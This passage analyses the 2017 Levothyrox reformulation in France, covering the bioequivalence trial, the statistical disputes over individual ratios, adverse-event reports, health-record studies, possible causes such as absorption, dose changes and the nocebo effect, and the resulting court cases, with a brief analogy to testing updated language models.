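Before the launch, Merck compared the two formulations in 204 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer took one large dose of each formulation at different times, and researchers measured the hormone in their blood for 72 hours after each dose. They added up the concentrations to get the total exposure, called the area under the curve.

The trial tested average bioequivalence. The new formulation would pass if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average exposures (new divided by old) lay between 0.90 and 1.11. Most drugs have to meet only the wider limits of 0.80 and 1.25. The two averages differed by less than 1%, and the new formulation passed. Singh recommends the same kind of test for compressed language models, but it can miss changes that cancel out in the average.

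The ANSM later published the raw data, and Concordet and colleagues calculated the ratio for each volunteer:

| New exposure divided by old | Volunteers, with baseline correction | Volunteers, without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.90 to 1.11 | 67 (32.8%) | 170 (83.3%) |
| 1.11 to 1.25 | 26 | 15 |
| Above 1.25 | 39 | 0 |

Baseline correction means subtracting the hormone already in a volunteer's blood before the dose. European guidelines require it, and it makes a large difference here because healthy people produce their own thyroid hormone. Suppose a volunteer's own hormone accounts for 100 units of exposure, the old tablet adds 40, and the new one adds 60. The ratio of new to old is 60/40, or 1.5, with the correction and 160/140, or 1.14, without it.

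Neither column shows what would happen in patients. The body responds to all the hormone in the blood, which is a reason to use the uncorrected figures. But a healthy thyroid can make less hormone when a tablet supplies more, and a patient with little or no thyroid function can't compensate. Merck's employees pointed out in a letter to the journal that the correction also adds noise, because it subtracts one imprecise measurement from another.

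*Authors' Reply to Coste et al* (2019) argues that even the uncorrected figures are a warning, because 17% of the volunteers fell outside the range and anything over 10% is suspicious. That threshold comes from FDA statisticians, who used the wider range of 0.80 to 1.25. The warning therefore depends almost entirely on the correction, since only 2 of the 204 volunteers (1%) fell outside the wider range without it, compared with 79 (39%) with it.

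Many people also fall outside the range with other drugs. *Authors' Reply to Krebs-Brown et al* (2019) cites trials of 14 common drugs in which an average of 16% of individual ratios were outside 0.80 to 1.25. The share reached 35% for two of the drugs. Concordet and colleagues see this as a weakness of average bioequivalence, and a more serious one for a drug that needs precise dosing.

### Individual bioequivalence

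Average bioequivalence suits a doctor choosing a product for a new patient, whose dose has yet to be set. A patient who already has the right dose of the old product needs to know whether the new one will have the same effect on them. In the 1990s, statisticians developed a stricter standard for this purpose, called individual bioequivalence. It combines three differences between the formulations, using the logarithm of exposure:

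individual bioequivalence measure = [(*μ*<sub>new</sub> − *μ*<sub>old</sub>)² + *σ*<sub>D</sub>² + (*σ*<sub>new</sub>² − *σ*<sub>old</sub>²)] / *σ*<sub>old</sub>²

The new formulation passes if the result is below a fixed limit. The first term is the difference between the two formulations' means, *μ*. The second, *σ*<sub>D</sub>², is the person-by-formulation interaction, which measures how much the true difference between the formulations varies from person to person. The third is the difference in the formulations' within-person variance, which is how much exposure varies when the same person takes the same formulation repeatedly. Dividing by the old formulation's variance allows larger differences for drugs whose absorption is erratic.

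Average bioequivalence covers only the first term. FDA statisticians regarded an interaction as important if *σ*<sub>D</sub> reached 0.15. At that level, 13.7% of people would have a true ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 even if the two averages were identical.

Regulators never adopted individual bioequivalence as a general requirement. Nicolas (2019), in *Comment on*, a letter about the Levothyrox analysis, explains that the same trial could pass either standard and fail the other. A product with a different average could pass individual bioequivalence if the new formulation is more consistent than the old one, because the third term of the formula is then negative and can offset the difference in means.

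### What one dose per person cannot show

In a separate letter, also titled *Comment on*, Lechat, Ropers and colleagues (2019) objected that ordinary variation could explain the individual ratios. They simulated 10,000 trials with identical averages, no interaction and the real trial's estimated within-person variation of 23.7%. Nearly all had at least as many volunteers outside the range as the real trial.

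If exposure varies by 23.7% from dose to dose, two doses of the same tablet would give a ratio outside 0.90 to 1.11 about 75% of the time. In fact, 67% of the volunteers had ratios outside that range, so their ratios were, if anything, less scattered than chance alone would predict.

However, as Concordet and colleagues answered in *Authors' Reply to Lechat et al* (2019), the simulation can't rule out an interaction either. Each volunteer took each formulation only once, so the trial could measure only a total:

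variance of the log ratio = *σ*<sub>D</sub>² + *σ*<sub>new</sub>² + *σ*<sub>old</sub>²

The figure of 23.7% comes from this total and already includes any interaction. Lechat and colleagues treated all of it as within-person variation, but other combinations fit the data equally well:

| Interaction (*σ*<sub>D</sub>) | Within-person variation, old formulation | Within-person variation, new formulation |
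|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.15 | 21% | 21% |
| None | 15.3% | 30% |

Concordet and colleagues found two earlier estimates for the old formulation in the published trial documents, and the last row uses the higher one, 15.3%. Estimates from different trials may not be comparable, so the row shows only a possible case.

If the cause is an interaction, some people need a new dose, which a doctor can find with blood tests. If the new tablets vary more from day to day, no fixed dose will suit the patient, and Concordet and colleagues say the manufacturer should then reconsider the formulation. They also argue that simulations should allow for an interaction that affects only a subgroup, perhaps 20% of patients. In *Authors' Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), they stress that they never claimed to have shown that the formulations differ for individuals, and they regard the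 ratios as a "warning signal".

Developers face the same problem when they judge an updated language model by running each test question only once. In this comparison, a volunteer corresponds to a test question and a dose to a run.

A drug trial can separate within-person variation from interaction by giving each person each formulation at least twice. The difference between two doses of the same formulation shows the within-person variation, and the rest of the total variation is interaction. According to Nicolas, the FDA requires this design for levothyroxine and also compares the within-person variation of the two products. European regulators instead narrowed the limits for the average.

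The number of volunteers is also in dispute. In *Why Were More Than 200 Subjects Required to Demonstrate the Bioequivalence* (2019), Concordet and colleagues argue that such a large trial defeats the purpose of the narrow limits. With 204 volunteers and 23.7% variation, the confidence interval extends about 4% on either side of the average ratio. With 24 volunteers, it would extend about 12%, and the product would fail even if the averages were identical. A product whose absorption is highly variable can therefore pass if the trial is large. But a large trial also measures the average more accurately, so testing the variation directly is a better solution than using fewer people.

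### The reports

Wémeau, Lehnert and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Safety Profiles of the New and Old Formulations of Levothyroxine*, compared reports of adverse events over two periods of about 15 months:

| | Old formulation (March 2015 to June 2016) | New formulation (March 2017 to June 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 295 | 42,775 |
| Medically confirmed reports | 149 | 5,503 |
| Share confirmed | 51% | 13% |
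| Share of cases that were not serious | 65.8% | 78.7% |

Reports rose 145-fold and medically confirmed reports 37-fold. The mix of events was broadly similar, with differences of 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points for the most common confirmed events. Wémeau and colleagues conclude that the new formulation's balance of benefits and risks is unchanged. At least one of them, Claire Castello-Bridoux, had a connection to the manufacturer. She signed a 2019 letter whose five signatories were all company employees, according to Concordet and colleagues.

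The similar mix is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the new tablets gave some patients too much or too little hormone, those patients would have the same symptoms that levothyroxine patients already reported when their dose was wrong, so the number of cases could rise sharply without changing the mix. If the percentages for seriousness refer to the confirmed reports, serious cases fell from 34% to 21% of the total, but their number rose from about 51 to about 1,170.

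Unlike most voluntary reports, these have a fairly well-known denominator. More than two million people took Levothyrox in both periods, so growth in the number of users can't explain the rise in reports. Concordet and colleagues cite an official count of 31,411 patients who reported a reaction in roughly the first 13 months, about 1.43% of those who switched. It remains unknown how much of the increase came from more illness and how much from a greater willingness to report it.

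ANSM's *Point d'actualité sur le Levothyrox et les autres médicaments* (2018) gives more detail on 17,310 cases from the first eight months. Patients had submitted 90% of the more recent ones. They most often described tiredness, headaches, insomnia, dizziness, depression, joint and muscle pain, and hair loss. All of these symptoms were known from the old formulation, but the agency called their frequency unprecedented and unexpected. It analysed 19 reported deaths and established no link with the new tablets.

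Of these cases, 1,745 had enough information about thyroid tests for detailed analysis. About a third of these patients had abnormal TSH. Concordet and colleagues quote a breakdown of 23% with too little thyroid hormone, 10% with too much and 67% with normal levels. Symptoms were similar in all three groups. These figures don't measure how often the switch upset patients' hormone levels, because they cover only people who complained and had usable test results. Some levothyroxine patients also have abnormal TSH without changing tablets.

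Reporting also became easier in 2017, the year of the switch, because the French health ministry opened a simpler online reporting site, according to *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*. But a general increase in reporting should have affected other drugs as well. At the regional centre in Nice, 1,372 of 1,544 reviewed patient reports from 2017 concerned Levothyrox, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. The new site may have made it easier for Levothyrox patients to report problems, but it doesn't explain why so many of the reports concerned that one drug.

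### Health records of two million patients

Health records include people who never file a report. EPI-PHARE's *Impact of Levothyrox formulation change on health and healthcare use in France* (2019) used national data on hospital stays, deaths, sick leave, doctor's visits and prescriptions. The researchers randomly divided Levothyrox patients aged 18 to 85 into two groups so that nobody appeared on both sides of the comparison. From one group they took 1,037,553 people who had started the new formulation between April and June 2017. They matched each with a similar person from the other group who was taking the old formulation in 2016. They followed each person until the end of that calendar year, for an average of seven and a half months.

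The results for serious outcomes are hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an event in the 2017 group by the rate in the 2016 group after adjusting for differences in health:

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisation for any cause | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Death | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.02 |
| Sick leave of at least a week (patients under 65) | 1.02 | 1.01 to 1.04 |

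The rise in sick leave probably had little to do with the tablets, because it was similar in the control group, people taking diabetes drugs. Visits to doctors rose from an average of 6.08 to 6.20 per patient, a 2% increase that amounts to about 125,000 extra visits across the 2017 group. The increase was confined to family doctors and endocrinologists, who treat hormone disorders, and to August through October.

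EPI-PHARE found no evidence of a higher risk of serious health problems. This is much better evidence than the reports for ruling out a large increase in deaths or hospital stays, since it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the drug. It is less informative about serious harm in a small minority. If the switch doubled the risk of hospitalisation for the 1.43% of patients who reported a reaction, the overall hazard ratio would rise by only 0.014. Such a small increase would be undetectable because hospitalisation was 5% lower in 2017 than in 2016, for reasons the comparison can't identify.

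The study also can't detect symptoms that weren't recorded. Someone who felt exhausted for three months but kept working and didn't see a doctor would count as healthy. Doctor visits are recorded, but a patient might have gone because they were ill, had read about the drug in the news or wanted a different brand.

### What made patients ill

Some patients may have absorbed the new tablets differently. Concordet and colleagues point to mannitol, which can make food and drugs move faster through the small intestine. In one experiment, about 2.3 grams of it reduced the absorption of the stomach drug cimetidine by 29%. A Levothyrox tablet contains only about 70 milligrams, and nobody knows whether that little affects the absorption of levothyroxine. Much smaller amounts of sorbitol, a closely related substance, have affected the absorption of some drugs, apparently more in some people than in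 others.

AlBathish, Gazy and Al Jamal (2025) found significant differences in how four levothyroxine products dissolved in the laboratory, in *A Comparative pH‐Dissolution Profile Analysis of Selected Commercial Levothyroxine Formulations in Lebanon*. Two of the four were the old and new versions of Euthyrox, the name under which Merck sells Levothyrox in many countries. This makes a difference in absorption more plausible, but tablets that dissolve differently can still produce the same hormone level in a person.

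Lechat and colleagues think the more likely cause was a change in dose. The old tablets could contain up to 110% of the labelled amount when they left the factory, to allow for losses in storage. The new ones had to contain 98% to 105% at release and at least 95% at the end of their shelf life. Some patients' daily dose could therefore have changed by up to 10%, depending on the age of their last box of old tablets. This would explain why some had too much hormone and others too little, and why the problems subsided after doctors adjusted doses.

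Concordet and colleagues reply that, if this is right, the trial should have compared the new tablets with a random sample of old ones from pharmacies, including some that had lost strength. Patients on the old formulation must also have moved between fresh and ageing boxes, yet there were only 295 reports in that period. Dosing could explain some of the illness in 2017, but it is hard to see how it could explain a 145-fold rise in reports.

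Publicity probably explains much of the rest. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (Roche, Robert and Salam, 2022) dates the heavy media coverage to August 2017, five months after the switch began and the same month the extra doctor's visits started. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Hormone levels take weeks to settle after a change in dose, so a patient who switched in June might have first sought help in August even without the coverage.

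Besides encouraging reporting, news stories can lead patients to expect harm from a drug, and this expectation can cause real symptoms, which researchers call the nocebo effect. *The Nocebo Effect* attributes a similar episode in New Zealand to expectation. In 2007, the maker of another levothyroxine product, Eltroxin, changed its tablets' inactive ingredients, colour, size and taste. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years and received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. The normal test results of two thirds of the French patients also fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the normal range for TSH is wide and a person's level can move away from what suits them without leaving it.

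Problems reported in Israel are harder to explain by expectation alone. The formulation of Eltroxin, another levothyroxine drug, changed there in February 2011, and doctors began to hear of patients with problems, mostly underactive or overactive thyroids. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, the doctors didn't know about the change and so didn't connect the problems with it. Eltroxin is a different product, so this doesn't show what happened in France, but it suggests that reformulating levothyroxine can disturb patients' hormone levels even without publicity.

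The most plausible explanation is that the switch left a minority of patients with the wrong effective dose, through changes in either absorption or tablet strength, and that publicity then added many reports and perhaps some symptoms. The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The trial measured absorption only in healthy people, and only once per formulation. The reports describe symptoms but don't establish their cause, and the health records show what happened to patients but contain little about how they felt.

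A blinded experiment could separate the tablets' effects from those of expectation. Patients who had felt ill on the new formulation would take each version more than once, for several months at a time, in random order and without knowing which it was. If they felt worse only on the new tablets, expectation could not explain the difference. Such an experiment is still possible in principle, because France has imported the old formulation as Euthyrox since October 2017. ANSM's *Médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2025) says supplies will last until the end of 2028.

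### The court cases

French courts have so far dealt mainly with what Merck told patients. A court in Lyon first found no fault in the launch. In June 2020, the city's appeal court disagreed and ordered Merck to pay €1,000 to each of 3,329 claimants for "moral harm", as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Levothyrox la cour d'appel de Lyon reconnaît une faute de Merck* reported. France's highest civil court rejected Merck's appeal in March 2022, in *Arrêt n° 255 FS-B* (2022). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Levothyrox la Cour de cassation rejette le pourvoi de Merck* reported that, under this ruling, a manufacturer can be at fault if a drug's composition changes and the package leaflet doesn't explicitly say so. The fault was a failure to inform patients, so the award doesn't establish that the new tablets were defective.

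A criminal case is also under way. An investigating judge in Marseille placed Merck under formal investigation in October 2022, a step that precedes any decision on a trial. According to *Drugmaker Merck placed under formal investigation in France over thyroid drug*, the company said the case concerned the information it had given, not the new formula. The ANSM came under investigation for deception in December 2022 and for aggravated deception in December 2024. In its *Communiqué Levothyrox* (2025), the agency acknowledges that some patients had difficulties with the switch but denies the offence. A court refused in May 2025 to cancel the investigation of the ANSM, which then announced an appeal to the highest court.
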